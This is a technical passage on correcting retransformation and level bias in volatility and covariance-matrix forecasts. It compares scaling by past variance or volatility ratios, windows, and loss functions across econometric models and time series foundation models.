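Multiplying volatility by this factor multiplies the variance by the factor's square, exp(v/4), but the correct multiplier for the variance is exp(v/2). Level matching therefore makes exactly half of the necessary correction on the log scale.

At a log variance error of 0.47, about the figure for American Express, v is 0.22. Scaling raises the variance forecast by a factor of 1.06 instead of the 1.12 needed, so a forecast that was 10.5 percent too low is still 5.4 percent too low.

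The same rule can bias a variance forecast that was already correct. If the forecast is the conditional mean, exp(m + v/2), its square root is higher than mean volatility. The average ratio is then exp(−v/8), or 0.973, and scaling lowers the variance forecast by 5.4 percent. Barthel and colleagues average simulated matrices to get their point forecasts, so level matching would introduce a bias if their simulations had the right error distribution.

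The problem arises even without normality or a log transform. As Brini notes, the mean variance equals the squared mean volatility plus the variance of volatility, and matching the level of volatility leaves out the second term.

Scaling can leave the bias in Cholesky forecasts uncorrected. In the earlier two-asset example, the volatility of asset 1 is one of the pieces that the model forecasts. Its forecast of 2 is right on average, so if every day in the window were like this one, the scaling factor would approach 1 and the variance forecast would stay at 4, below the conditional mean of 4.20. For asset 2, if the errors in b and c are unrelated, scaling would raise the variance forecast from 5 to about 5.11, still below the conditional mean of 5.25.

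A simple remedy is to average the ratios of observed to forecast variance and multiply the volatility forecast by the square root of that average. Brini rescales on the variance scale. The covariance matrix again keeps its correlations and stays positive definite, but its variances have the right level.

The covariances may not match their observed levels. Suppose the errors in two log variances are normal, with variances of 0.2 and a covariance of 0.1, and the correlation between the assets is known.

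| Quantity | Correct factor | Scaling based on volatility ratios | Scaling based on variance ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each variance | 1.105 | 1.051 | 1.105 |
| Covariance | 1.078 | 1.051 | 1.105 |

Scaling by volatility ratios makes the covariance 2.5 percent too low, and scaling by variance ratios makes it 2.5 percent too high. Neither method is right in general, because the correct factor depends on how the two assets' errors move together, which can't be measured from either asset alone. For a portfolio split equally between two assets with the same naive variance and a correlation of 0.5, volatility ratios make the portfolio variance 4.1 percent too low, while variance ratios make it 0.8 percent too high.

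### Choosing the correction window

A factor estimated over a short window is noisy, but a long window may include data from conditions that no longer hold. The table shows the factor's standard error as a percentage of the factor, assuming independent, normally distributed errors in log variance with a standard deviation of 0.47.

| Days in the window | Mean of volatility ratios | Mean of variance ratios |
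|---|---|---|
| 22 | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 250 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 502 | 1.1% | 2.2% |

The volatility factor should be 1.028 here, an adjustment of 2.8 percent. With a one-month window, the factor's standard error is larger than this adjustment, and it falls to 2.8 percent only with a window of about 77 days. For variance ratios, the adjustment is 11.7 percent, and the standard error falls to that size with about 23 days. A month of data is therefore too short for either adjustment unless the forecasts have other, much larger level errors.

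Longer horizons require even longer windows. The errors of 22-day-ahead forecasts made on consecutive days are strongly correlated because they share most of the same shocks. In the stationary process used earlier, with a coefficient of 0.9 on the previous value, 250 such forecasts give about as much information about the average log error as 16 independent ones. Each horizon also needs its own factor, because the bias usually grows with the horizon.

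To see how staleness affects the choice, suppose the log of the correct factor drifts as a random walk with a daily standard deviation of q. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single day's log ratio and n the number of days in the window. The error variance of the estimated log factor is approximately

σ²/n + q²n/3

The first term is noise. The second arises because the correct factor was different on the days being averaged. The sum is smallest at n = √3·σ/q. For volatility ratios, σ is about 0.24. The best window is then about 415 days if q is 0.001, which implies a typical drift of 1.6 percent over a year, and about 83 days if q is 0.005, which implies 8 percent.

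Real changes are often more abrupt. Suppose that observed volatility is 1.5 times the forecast on each of 20 crisis days, and equal to the forecast on the other 80 days of a 100-day window. The correction is too small for most of the crisis, and the factor afterward is 1.10. If the forecasts are then accurate again, scaling makes them 10 percent too high until the crisis days begin to leave the window.

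Exponential weights reduce the influence of old ratios gradually. Barthel and colleagues use such weights for a different purpose, averaging past correlations to choose a vine. With a smoothing parameter of 0.995, each day has 99.5 percent of the next day's weight, and the last six months have about half the total weight. With 0.98, the last month and a half has about half. If the ratios were independent, factors calculated with these weights would be about as noisy as those from equally weighted windows of 399 and 99 days.

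### Delayed outcomes and future data

At the end of day 1,000, someone forecasting variance 22 days ahead knows the outcomes only of forecasts issued up to day 978. The newest ratio therefore comes from a forecast issued a month ago, and it helps correct the forecast for day 1,022. The same delay applies to forecasts of total variance over the next 22 days. If a crisis starts on day 990, forecasts issued since then cannot yet affect the correction factor.

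A program can easily use outcomes that are not yet known if it pairs each forecast with its outcome and then selects the latest pairs by issue date. On day 1,000, it would include forecasts issued on days 979 to 999, whose outcomes lie on days 1,001 to 1,021. Because volatility is persistent, those outcomes are highly informative about day 1,022. When fitting regressions for longer horizons, Brini avoids this mistake by using the latest 1,000 days whose outcomes are available on the forecast date.

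Estimating a single correction factor from the whole test period uses future data. If the factor is the ratio of the observed mean to the forecast mean, the corrected forecasts match the observed average by construction, so their lack of bias is not evidence that the method works. Choosing the window length that performs best in the test period also uses future data, though less obviously. In a fair test, the forecaster chooses the window using earlier data and updates the factor only as new outcomes arrive.

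Ratios from an old model's forecasts describe that model's errors, so they may not suit a new model. The forecaster can instead run the new model on past dates, giving it only the data available on each date, and compute the ratios from those forecasts. Fitted values from a model estimated on the whole history are a poor substitute, because the estimation already used the outcomes.

### What the factor absorbs

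Level matching corrects retransformation bias and other level errors together, without separating them. If a log model's errors are normal with mean b and variance v, the average variance ratio approaches exp(b + v/2), the combined factor given earlier.

This is an advantage when the forecaster needs the right level and the causes are likely to last. For example, if a simulation assumes too small an error variance, scaling by variance ratios corrects the level even if nobody finds the mistake. Scaling can also help when a model doesn't report a mean. For some models, Brini approximates the mean by averaging nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and so leaves out the tails. A scaling factor can make up for the missing tails on average without an estimate of their shape.

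The factor is a misleading measure of retransformation bias. Brini found that realized variance exceeded the squared volatility forecasts by 3 to 72 percent on average, depending on the model and horizon. Squaring a mean volatility forecast accounts for some of this gap, but the models also differ in what their point forecasts represent and in how well they predict the level.

Offsetting errors are harder to notice. In the earlier example of a recession that cancels the retransformation bias, the factor is 1.00. When the recession ends, the correct factor becomes 1.12, but the estimated factor is still 1.00 at first because the window is full of recession months. The variance-based correction would then have been better, provided the estimate of v was good.

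The average log ratio is the average log error, so as before it estimates b. The log of the average ratio estimates b + v/2, so comparing the two helps to separate a shift in the model from retransformation bias. If the average variance ratio is 1.12, its log is 0.113. An average log ratio near zero would then point to retransformation bias, while one of 0.10 would point mostly to a shift in the model. A forecaster could use a short window to estimate b, which may change quickly, and a longer one to estimate v/2, the difference between the two quantities.

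Forecasters also need to know whether someone has already corrected the forecasts. A factor estimated from naive forecasts should multiply only naive forecasts. If the variance factor exp(v/2) is 1.12 and the forecaster applies it twice, the total adjustment is about 1.25. A factor estimated from the corrected forecasts avoids this, because it will be close to 1 if the first correction worked.

Level matching can also help explain why one model outperforms another. A model whose forecasts have a better average level can have a lower QLIKE even if it tracks changes in volatility no more closely. To measure this effect, Brini rescales every model's forecasts by its past variance ratios and compares them with Log-HAR forecasts rescaled the same way. If the gap between two models disappears after rescaling, it came mainly from their levels.

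## Tests on covariance matrix forecasts

Barthel and colleagues applied level matching to 36 forecasting models, and it lowered the error of every one, though only by 0.1 to 1.2 percent. The reductions were largest for models that ignored the links between forecast errors, so at least part of the gain came from repairing those models rather than from removing retransformation bias.

### The six-stock test

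The data cover 2,156 trading days from January 2000 to July 2008 for American Express, Citigroup, General Electric, Home Depot, IBM and JPMorgan. Barthel and colleagues fitted each model to 502 days of data, about two years, and used it to make one-day forecasts for the next 22 days. They then moved the window forward 22 days and refitted the model. The scaling factors required a year of past forecasts, which left 1,368 days to score, starting in early 2003.

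To score a forecast, they subtracted the forecast matrix from the realized covariance matrix and added up the squares of all 36 entries. The square root of this sum is the Frobenius norm, and the reported error is the root mean square of this norm over all scored days.

The models differ in three ways. The pieces of the matrix come from one of three vines or from the Cholesky factor. They follow either HAR models or ARFIMA models, in which the effect of old shocks fades very slowly. The simulations link the errors of all 21 pieces, some of them, or none. The table shows how much level matching reduces forecast error on average.

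| Links between the errors | ARFIMA models | HAR models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45% | 1.00% |
| Only among variances and ordinary correlations (vines only) | 0.28% | 0.76% |
| Among all pieces | 0.15% | 0.49% |

Scaling reduced the error most, from 6.7900 to 6.7085, for a HAR model with no links and a vine deliberately built around weak correlations. It reduced the error least, from 6.5685 to 6.5619, for an ARFIMA model with all pieces linked, which was the most accurate model before and after scaling. Using the previous day's realized matrix as the forecast gave an error of 7.29.

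### Where the gains came from

If the simulations had been right, level matching should have raised the error slightly, because it lowers variance forecasts that are already correct. For a single variance with normal log errors and an error variance of 0.22, scaling would raise the root mean squared error of a correct forecast by about 0.6 percent and lower that of a naive forecast from the same model by about 1.6 percent. The error fell in all 36 models, so their simulated forecasts probably had level errors of their own.

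The scaling factors cannot explain why the gains depend on the links. Each stock's factor depends only on its variance forecasts, which the links do not affect. For example, linking the error in Citigroup's log variance to the error in JPMorgan's changes the simulated covariance but not the average variance of either stock. All 15 vine models with HAR pieces use the same model for log variances, so their variance forecasts and scaling factors are the same apart from simulation noise.

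The difference must come from the covariances. Suppose the errors in two log variances each have a variance of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5. A simulation that ignores the correlation makes the average product of the two volatilities 2.5 percent too low, which also lowers the covariance forecast. Barthel and colleagues found such dependence in the two years to July 2008, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.2 to 0.5 among the variances and ordinary correlations. A factor above 1 helps more when the covariances are already too low, so the pattern suggests that the factors were mostly above 1 on the volatile days that count most.

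Scaling was a poor substitute for modelling the links between the pieces. In the HAR model with the largest gain, scaling lowered the error from 6.7900 to 6.7085, while linking all the pieces with a normal copula, without scaling, lowered it to 6.6575. Ignoring the links raised the error by 0.133 before scaling and still raised it by 0.093 afterwards.

Level errors also account for part of the difference between HAR and ARFIMA. With the vine that Barthel and colleagues recommend and all pieces linked by a normal copula, scaling both models cut the ARFIMA model's advantage by nearly half, from 0.063 to 0.034.

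### A few large variances dominate the matrix error

Because the score squares errors in units of variance, turbulent days and volatile stocks dominate it. The standard deviations that Chiriac and Voev report for the same data give a rough idea of how much each entry counts. The variances of Citigroup and JPMorgan and the covariance between them are only three of the 21 distinct entries, but they account for about 41 percent of the total squared variation. (This calculation reverses an apparent swap in the published table, where the row for JPMorgan's variance has a negative minimum and the large values expected there appear in the row for its covariance with IBM.)

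The score therefore says little about correlations, especially on calm days. The table compares it with the multivariate version of QLIKE, which for a forecast matrix F, a realized matrix Y and n assets is

tr(F⁻¹Y) − log det(F⁻¹Y) − n

With one asset, this is the ordinary QLIKE. Both examples have two assets with equal variances and a realized correlation of 0.5.

| Mistake | Squared matrix error | Multivariate QLIKE |
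|---|---|---|
| Calm day, variances of 1: the forecast correlation is 0 | 0.5 | 0.288 |
| Crisis day, variances of 100: every entry is 10% too low | 250 | 0.012 |

A modest level error in the crisis adds 500 times as much squared-error loss as missing the correlation entirely on the calm day. Under multivariate QLIKE, missing the correlation adds about 25 times as much loss as the level error. A level correction can therefore look valuable under squared error even if the correlation forecasts are poor. In the six-stock test, scaling left the correlations unchanged, so the gains provide no evidence about correcting Fisher z bias.

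A few days could also account for the smallest gains. For the most accurate model, scaling reduced total squared error by about 119 units over the 1,368 days. On a day when a stock's realized variance is 50 and the forecast is 20, raising the forecast to 21 reduces squared error by 59 units, so two such days would be enough. All six stocks had at least one day with a realized variance above 50 in the full sample. The largest gain, about 1,500 units, depends less on a few days, since it would take about 25 such days to produce it.

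Counting 36 separate successes is also misleading because the models cover the same stocks and days and use only four sets of variance forecasts: HAR and ARFIMA, each with vines and with the Cholesky factor.

### The model confidence set

To test for differences between models, Barthel and colleagues used the model confidence set, a method by Hansen, Lunde and Nason that avoids comparing every pair separately. They did not test whether the difference between scaled and unscaled forecasts was statistically significant.

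The procedure starts with all the models and tests whether their expected losses are equal. If the test rejects equality, the analyst removes the worst-performing model and tests the rest again, until the test no longer rejects. At a 5 percent level, the remaining set contains the best model with about 95 percent probability in large samples. Like a confidence interval, the set is larger when the data are noisy, so a model may stay in it only because there is too little evidence to remove it.

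The comparison covered ten of the models in each of 11 half-year periods, at a 10 percent level, and all ten remained in almost every period. Barthel and colleagues do not specify whether these forecasts were scaled, but either way, the result doesn't show that scaling has no effect. A model's scaled and unscaled forecasts have nearly the same errors each day, so testing the difference directly could detect a much smaller effect than comparing unrelated models. Such a test would include both versions of each model and use the full 1,368 days.

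Chiriac and Voev's results illustrate how much a test's ability to distinguish between forecasts depends on the number of observations. They compared the realized risk of portfolios based on different forecasts. At a one-day horizon, portfolios based on their Cholesky model had an average annualized standard deviation of 12.669 percent, compared with 12.676 percent for a HAR version. With 648 observations, the 5 percent confidence set excluded the HAR version. At ten days, the gap was again 0.007 percentage points (13.016 against 13.023), but with only 64 observations both models stayed in the set.

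### Results for Cholesky forecasts

In their 2010 article, Chiriac and Voev did not correct the forecasts, citing theoretical caveats and a lack of empirical justification. They forecast the same six stocks from January 2006 to July 2008 over one, five and ten days, re-estimating the models with all available data each time.

Their main model, a multivariate ARFIMA model of the Cholesky factor, had the lowest one-day error, at 3.897. The same model applied to the matrix logarithm had an error of 3.937. When they built ten-day forecasts from successive daily forecasts, the errors per day were 3.515 and 3.610. When they modelled ten-day totals directly, the matrix logarithm was slightly better, at 3.700 against 3.716. The two transformations produce different biases, so one might take the similar errors as a sign that retransformation bias hardly matters. But both sets of forecasts could be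 too low by similar amounts. (These errors are not comparable with the 6.6 in the other six-stock test, because the two studies appear to average the daily errors differently.)

Direct comparisons of corrected and uncorrected Cholesky forecasts are scarce. In the tests of the theoretical formula described earlier, Chiriac and Voev found that the correction made no significant difference. Halbleib and Voev found that it raised the errors, but they may have applied it with the wrong sign. Their regressions of outcomes on forecasts support this suspicion. The correction changed the share of variation explained by at most 0.004 in any comparison. Adding a constant to every forecast, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change this share. The correction therefore barely affected how well the forecasts tracked the outcomes, and the extra error must have come mostly from their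 level or scale.

The clearest figures on level matching come from the Cholesky models of Barthel and colleagues. With linked errors, scaling lowered the forecast error by 0.18 percent in the ARFIMA versions and 0.36 percent in the HAR versions. Without linked errors, the reductions were 0.44 and 0.79 percent, respectively. Barthel and colleagues report that Brechmann and colleagues also advocate a correction based on past data for their own Cholesky model, which uses a copula.

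All of these comparisons use one-day forecasts, so the results could differ at longer horizons.

Researchers have no standard practice. Some leave Cholesky forecasts uncorrected, and others scale them by past ratios. The matrix-variate log-normal model of 2026 uses a second-order adjustment.

### What portfolio tests can detect

Investors use covariance forecasts to choose portfolios, so researchers often test whether better forecasts lead to lower risk. Each day, they find the portfolio with the lowest forecast variance, sometimes for a given expected return, and then calculate the variance it actually had.

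Such a test cannot detect an error in the overall level of the forecasts. Multiplying the whole matrix by 1.2 raises the forecast variance of every portfolio by 20 percent, so the portfolio with the lowest forecast variance stays the same. Level matching changes the portfolio weights only because each stock has its own correction factor.

Suppose two assets have equal volatilities and a correlation of 0.5. The minimum-variance portfolio puts half the money in each. Scaling the volatilities by 1.05 and 1.10 changes the weights to about 55 and 45 percent. If the original forecast was right, this scaling raises the portfolio's variance only from 0.750 to 0.752 times that of a single asset. Small changes in the weights have little effect on risk near the minimum, so even a useful correction may not produce a visible improvement.

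Barthel and colleagues chose portfolios for a range of target returns over the 1,368 days. They don't say whether they scaled the forecasts first, so the results can't show whether level matching helped investors. But the results do show that a lower matrix error doesn't always mean a less risky portfolio. The table compares five models by the annualized standard deviation of portfolios with the same average realized return.

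| Model | Matrix error, unscaled | Matrix error, scaled | Risk at a 7.5% return | Risk at a 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARFIMA, recommended vine, all pieces linked | 6.569 | 6.562 | 12.52% | 14.28% |
| ARFIMA, Cholesky | 6.619 | 6.608 | 12.46% | 14.15% |
| HAR, recommended vine, all pieces linked | 6.631 | 6.596 | 12.48% | 14.14% |
| HAR, recommended vine, some pieces linked | 6.652 | 6.612 | 12.46% | 14.08% |
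| HAR, Cholesky | 6.684 | 6.660 | 12.47% | 14.15% |

The model with the lowest matrix error produced the riskiest portfolios at both returns. The HAR model with only some pieces linked had the lowest risk of all ten models, although most of the others had lower matrix errors.

Barthel and colleagues also compare the risk that each model predicted for its own portfolios, and the vine models look clearly better than the Cholesky models on this measure. This comparison does depend on the level of the forecasts, but it favours models that forecast too low. Multiplying every forecast matrix by 0.81 would cut the predicted risk by 10 percent without changing any of the portfolios.

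Halbleib and Voev's portfolio test used only uncorrected forecasts, so it did not show whether a correction would help. Over 200 days, with six stocks and short selling allowed, the Cholesky model's portfolios had an annualized standard deviation of 12.30 percent, compared with 12.95 and 13.15 percent for two GARCH models based on daily returns. The lower standard deviation is evidence for the Cholesky model, or for using intraday data.

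To test the level, a researcher can divide the average realized variance of a portfolio by its average forecast variance. The ratio should be close to 1 over a long period. A portfolio with fixed weights is best, because an optimizer gives more weight to assets whose risk the model happens to underestimate. The ratio for a minimum-variance portfolio can therefore exceed 1 even if every entry of the forecast matrix is right on average.

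Value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1 percent, also depends on the level of the volatility forecasts. Brechmann and colleagues found that their vine copula models required less capital under this measure because their forecasts were smoother and more accurate. Volatility forecasts that are too low also reduce the capital required, so lower capital is an advantage only if losses do not exceed value-at-risk too often. With normal returns, a volatility forecast that is 5 percent too low raises the share of days with excess losses from 1 percent to about 1.36 percent. Over 1,368 days, that is about 19 days instead of 14. The standard deviation of this count from chance alone is almost four days, so the error may be undetectable even with five years of data.

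## Tests on single volatility series

The tests on covariance matrices all used one-day forecasts. Tests on single volatility series extend to a month ahead, and their results depend heavily on the horizon. In the largest comparison, level matching lowered the QLIKE of Log-HAR by 2.4 percent one day ahead but raised it by 12.5 percent 22 days ahead. Level matching also changed which model ranked first.

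### Brini's comparison of 17 models

Brini compared eight econometric models with nine time series foundation models. A foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a large collection of series, mostly from outside finance, so that it can forecast a new series without being trained on it. The data cover 50 assets (40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts) and run to January 2026. Every model forecasts a single day's volatility 1, 5 or 22 days ahead. The econometric models and most of the foundation models use the last 1,000 days of data.

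Brini used Log-HAR as the benchmark, dividing each model's average QLIKE by Log-HAR's for each asset and then averaging the ratios over the 50 assets. A ratio of 0.98 means a loss about 2 percent below Log-HAR's. Without level correction, only Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), the smallest of the foundation models, had a ratio below 1 at every horizon (0.984, 0.989 and 0.988).

### From log volatility to variance

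Brini applies two nonlinear transformations to a Log-HAR forecast before scoring it with QLIKE. The first converts log volatility to volatility, using the variance-based correction, and the second squares the result because QLIKE compares variances. Squaring even a correct forecast of mean volatility gives a value below the mean variance, as also happens when level matching uses volatility ratios. Only models fitted to logs need the first transformation, but every model that forecasts volatility needs the second, including foundation models that don't use logs. Three HAR variants avoid both by forecasting variance directly.

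Suppose the log volatility forecast is m and its error is normal with variance v. The corrected volatility forecast is then exp(m + v/2). Its square is exp(2m + v), but the mean variance is exp(2m + 2v), which is higher by a factor of exp(v). In Brini's tests, the variance-based correction raises one-day volatility forecasts by about 4 percent, which implies that v is about 0.08. Realized variance should therefore average about 8 percent above the squared forecasts. For Log-HAR, it averaged 12.5 percent above.

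Very little of that gap comes from misjudging the level of log volatility. Log-HAR's one-day volatility forecasts were on average 0.034 above the outcomes on the log scale, and the correction alone should put them about 0.04 above. The excess over 8 percent more likely comes from errors that have fatter tails than the normal distribution, or a variance that changes over time.

The standard regression test does not detect the problem. When Brini regressed realized volatility on Log-HAR's one-day forecasts, the average slope was 1.036 and the average intercept was close to zero. The test rejected unbiasedness for only 2 percent of the assets. The regression checks forecasts of volatility, which were about right, but the forecasts were too low for variance.

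Across all models and horizons, the gap ranged from 3 percent for HAR-J one day ahead to 72 percent for the foundation model Moirai 2.0 at 22 days. HAR-J is one of the variants that forecast variance directly, and it adds a term for price jumps.

### Rankings before and after a level correction

Brini recomputed the loss ratios in two ways. One applies the log-normal formula, exp(2m + 2v), to the three models fitted to logs (Log-HAR, ARFIMA and ARMA), where v is the error variance at the relevant horizon. It leaves the other 14 models unchanged.

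The second is level matching for all 17 models. On each forecast date, Brini takes the model's last 250 forecasts with known outcomes, averages the ratios of realized to forecast variance, and multiplies the new variance forecast by that average. The forecast stays unchanged until 22 outcomes are available. The procedure uses only information available at the time.

The table gives the one-day results. Each ratio compares a model with Log-HAR after the same treatment, so Log-HAR is always at 1.

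| Model | Realized variance ÷ forecast | Uncorrected | Log-normal formula | Rescaled by past ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-HAR | 1.125 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TTM | 1.052 | 0.984 | 1.014 | 1.016 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.151 | 0.997 | 1.028 | 0.980 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.203 | 1.039 | 1.072 | 0.983 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 1.223 | 1.065 | 1.098 | 0.991 |
| HAR-J | 1.030 | 1.181 | 1.218 | 1.200 |

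TTM is the best of these models before rescaling but trails Log-HAR afterward, while three foundation models that forecast too low a variance move ahead of Log-HAR. The log-normal column is harder to interpret because that correction improves the benchmark but isn't applied to the foundation models.

The change in TTM's position is about as large as the difference in level implies. If A is the average ratio of realized to forecast variance, the best fixed scaling factor lowers average QLIKE by

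A − 1 − log A

This is 0.0072 for Log-HAR and 0.0013 for TTM. The difference is 3.0 percent of Log-HAR's average QLIKE of 0.194, close to the 3.2 percentage point rise in TTM's ratio. So TTM led before rescaling because its variance forecasts were about 7 percent higher, with no sign that it followed changes in volatility more closely.

Brini also gave each foundation model log volatility instead of volatility as input, and converted the forecasts back with the variance-based correction. For TTM and Sundial, another foundation model, the spread of the log forecast errors changed by at most 1.5 percent, but the one-day loss ratios moved in opposite directions, from 0.984 to 0.993 for TTM and from 0.999 to 0.975 for Sundial. The conversion lowered TTM's forecasts, which were already among the highest, and raised those of most other models. After rescaling, the loss ratios of the two versions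 of TTM were within 0.003 of each other at one and five days.

Some gaps remain after rescaling. Brini trained boosted trees and a feedforward neural network separately on each asset's history. Rescaling lowered the one-day ratio only from 1.171 to 1.139 for the trees and from 1.142 to 1.106 for the network. Their forecasts were at about the right level, but their log errors were 5 to 6 percent more dispersed than Log-HAR's, and multiplying the forecasts by a constant cannot reduce that dispersion.

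Changing the loss also reverses some rankings. Chronos-Bolt has a lower average squared error than Log-HAR at every horizon but a higher QLIKE. Brini computes squared error on volatility, where the best forecast is mean volatility, so a model can have a low squared error and still forecast too low a variance.

### When rescaling does harm

The next table compares all forecasts with uncorrected Log-HAR, because ratios to a rescaled benchmark do not show whether rescaling improved the forecasts. Brini reports the rescaled figures for Log-HAR and TTM directly. The other corrected figures, given to two decimals, are approximations calculated from the published ratios.

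| Model | Days ahead | Uncorrected | Log-normal formula | Rescaled by past ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-HAR | 1 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.976 |
| Log-HAR | 5 | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0.988 |
| Log-HAR | 22 | 1.000 | 1.04 | 1.125 |
| ARFIMA | 1 | 1.016 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| ARFIMA | 5 | 1.060 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| ARFIMA | 22 | 1.104 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| TTM | 1 | 0.984 | – | 0.992 |
| TTM | 5 | 0.989 | – | 1.004 |
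| TTM | 22 | 0.988 | – | 1.105 |

Rescaling improved Log-HAR's variance forecasts at one and five days but made them much worse at 22 days, even though that was where they were most biased downward, with realized variance averaging 31 percent above them. It made TTM's forecasts worse at every horizon. At 22 days, the published ratios imply that rescaling increased the loss for 13 of the 17 models, and only Moirai 2.0 clearly improved.

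The formula did better at 22 days than rescaling by past ratios. It cut ARFIMA's loss by about 10 percent, whereas rescaling raised it by 3 or 4 percent. ARFIMA's uncorrected forecasts left much room for improvement because they allow only for the one-day error variance at every horizon. The formula did not improve log-HAR's forecasts at 22 days, possibly because the model's day-by-day recursion already adds a correction at each step.

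The affine correction follows the same pattern. Brini estimated it by regressing realized volatility on all past forecasts with known outcomes. The table shows average QLIKE excluding the first year, which Brini reserved for estimation.

| Days ahead | Log-HAR, uncorrected | Log-HAR, affine correction | TTM, uncorrected | TTM, affine correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.192 | 0.198 |
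| 5 | 0.298 | 0.308 | 0.293 | 0.317 |
| 22 | 0.545 | 0.798 | 0.535 | 0.750 |

At 22 days it raised the loss of all 17 models, by between 12 and 81 percent.

TTM's loss at one day has a different cause. Its volatility forecasts were slightly above mean volatility, which brought their squares closer to mean variance and partly offset the error from squaring. The regression removes this offset by correcting the forecasts toward mean volatility. With TTM's average coefficients, a slope of 1.010 and an intercept of −0.0004, the correction lowers the variance forecast for a typical stock by about 4.5 percent. Regressing realized variance on the variance forecasts would avoid this problem, but a few crisis days would dominate that regression even more.

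### Is estimation error the reason?

The affine correction harms forecasts at longer horizons, which Brini attributes to the forecasts overlapping. Because of the overlap, even a long record contains few independent errors, so the error in the estimated coefficients outweighs the bias they remove. The same argument applies to the scaling factor.

The ARFIMA results support this. The formula and the past ratios are both meant to correct the same low forecast level, but only the ratios require averaging past outcomes at that horizon, and only the ratios made the forecasts worse.

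Comparing the gain from the best fixed factor with the actual gain from rescaling also gives a rough size for the estimation error.

| Days ahead | Log-HAR: gain from best fixed factor | Actual gain from rescaling | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 22 | 7.7% | −12.5% | 20.2% |

If estimation error is responsible, the shortfall should be similar for models with very different biases, and it is. At 22 days, the same calculation gives a shortfall of about 20 percent of Log-HAR's loss for HAR-J, 24 percent for TTM and 26 percent for Moirai 2.0, although realized variance averaged 17, 39 and 72 percent above their respective forecasts. This also explains why Moirai 2.0 gained from rescaling, since at 22 days rescaling reduces loss only if realized variance averages at least 50 to 60 percent above the forecasts, compared with about 8 percent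 at one day.

But overlap alone seems too weak to produce a 20 percent shortfall. In the stationary process used earlier, 250 forecasts made 22 days ahead are equivalent to about 16 independent ones. With normal errors twice as variable as at one day, which is roughly what Brini finds, noise in the factor would raise Log-HAR's loss by 5 to 6 percent.

The crash of March 2020 probably accounts for much of the rest. Suppose volatility jumps without warning and realized variance is 15 times the forecast until the model can adjust. A model that forecasts 22 days ahead misses for 22 days. If the other 228 ratios in the window are 1, the scaling factor rises to 2.23 and stays there until those days leave the window, almost a year later. If the unscaled forecasts become accurate again before then, scaling them adds 0.25 to QLIKE, half of Log-HAR's average loss at that horizon. A one-day model might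 miss for only two days, which would raise its factor to 1.11 and add 0.005 to QLIKE.

The timing makes this worse, because the factor rises only after the crash outcomes are known, when the forecasts have already gone up. Log-HAR's 22-day forecasts then tend to be too high. Their average slope in the regression over the whole period is 0.50, so a forecast of high volatility should move about halfway back toward normal, but the larger factor raises it further.

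For the 40 stocks, the first forecasts with the affine correction date from around the beginning of 2020, so the coefficients in use when the crash came were based on little more than one calm year. Brini gives yearly results only for uncorrected forecasts, so they don't show how much of the correction's harm comes from the crash. Estimation error is a good explanation for the harm in this sample, but a sample without such a crash might show much less.

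Another comparison suggests that estimating extra parameters reduces accuracy more at long horizons. *Modeling and Forecasting Realized Volatility with Multivariate Fractional Brownian Motion* (2025) forecast volatility from 2007 to January 2025 and converted log forecasts using the log-normal mean. Two vector versions of Log-HAR, which model several series together, had squared errors 2 to 3 percent higher than those of the ordinary Log-HAR at one day and 10 to 15 percent higher at 20 days. Every log model used the log-normal correction, so this comparison does not test it.

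### Corrected log forecasts and corrected GARCH forecasts

Appiah and colleagues applied past ratios both to log models, which need a correction, and to GARCH models, which do not because they forecast the variance directly. The correction lowered QLIKE in all four cases for the log models' five-day forecasts, tested from January 2020 to October 2026.

| Model of log variance | Training data | Change in QLIKE from the correction |
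|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | last 1,008 days | −0.021 |
| Linear regression | all data since 2004 | −0.010 |
| Boosted trees | last 1,008 days | −0.038 |
| Boosted trees | all data since 2004 | −0.009 |

Unlike Brini's Log-HAR forecasts, these forecasts had not already been corrected, so there was more bias to remove. The linear model outperformed the trees with and without the correction. The evidence for any one of these gains is not conclusive. For the trees trained on all data, the 95 percent interval for the change includes zero.

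Appiah and colleagues also fitted a model of the variance by minimizing QLIKE directly, which requires no back-transformation and so avoids retransformation bias. Using all data, its average loss was −3.2070, against −3.2065 for the corrected linear model and −3.1962 for the uncorrected one. Their version of QLIKE can be negative because it omits a term that does not depend on the forecast. The correction removed nearly all of the difference in loss between the log regression and the model fitted to QLIKE.

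For GARCH, multiplying by the average of up to 504 past ratios of outcome to forecast raised QLIKE by about 0.006 in all four versions, and also raised squared error. Noise alone could cause this, because the outcome in that test is a single squared daily return, a very noisy measurement of variance. If the ratio has a variance of 6, which is plausible for fat-tailed returns, the average of 504 ratios has a standard error of 11 percent, and an error of that size raises QLIKE by about 0.006.

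Even where the correction helps on average, it cannot fix a forecast that is far off. On 12 March 2020, the trees trained on recent data forecast an annualized variance of 0.038 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and the outcome was 0.755. The scaling factor of 1.53 raised the forecast only to 0.058. The linear model trained on the same days forecast 3.49, which was already too high, and its factor of 1.44 raised that to 5.04.

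### Comparing models before or after a correction

Brini uses uncorrected forecasts for the main comparison because foundation models are appealing for their ability to forecast a series without a history of their own errors, and a level correction requires that history. Someone who has just started to forecast a new asset has no past ratios to average. For that user, a model that gets the level right without correction is better, and TTM's lead is justified.

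Correcting forecasts before comparing them matters because the models do not all forecast the same quantity, so a small difference in QLIKE may reflect only how a model summarizes its forecast distribution. The uncorrected ranking can also mislead a user who has a record to correct with. At one day, rescaled TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2.0 score about 0.96 relative to uncorrected Log-HAR, clearly better than TTM's 0.984, but neither looks attractive before rescaling. Rescaled Log-HAR scores 0.976, about the same as the uncorrected average of Log-HAR and TTM, at 0.978.

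Correcting every model also affects the comparison between models. At 22 days, TTM ranks first after rescaling, with 0.982, but its loss is 12 percent higher than before. A forecaster who compared the two losses would not use the rescaled forecasts, so their ranking has little practical value.

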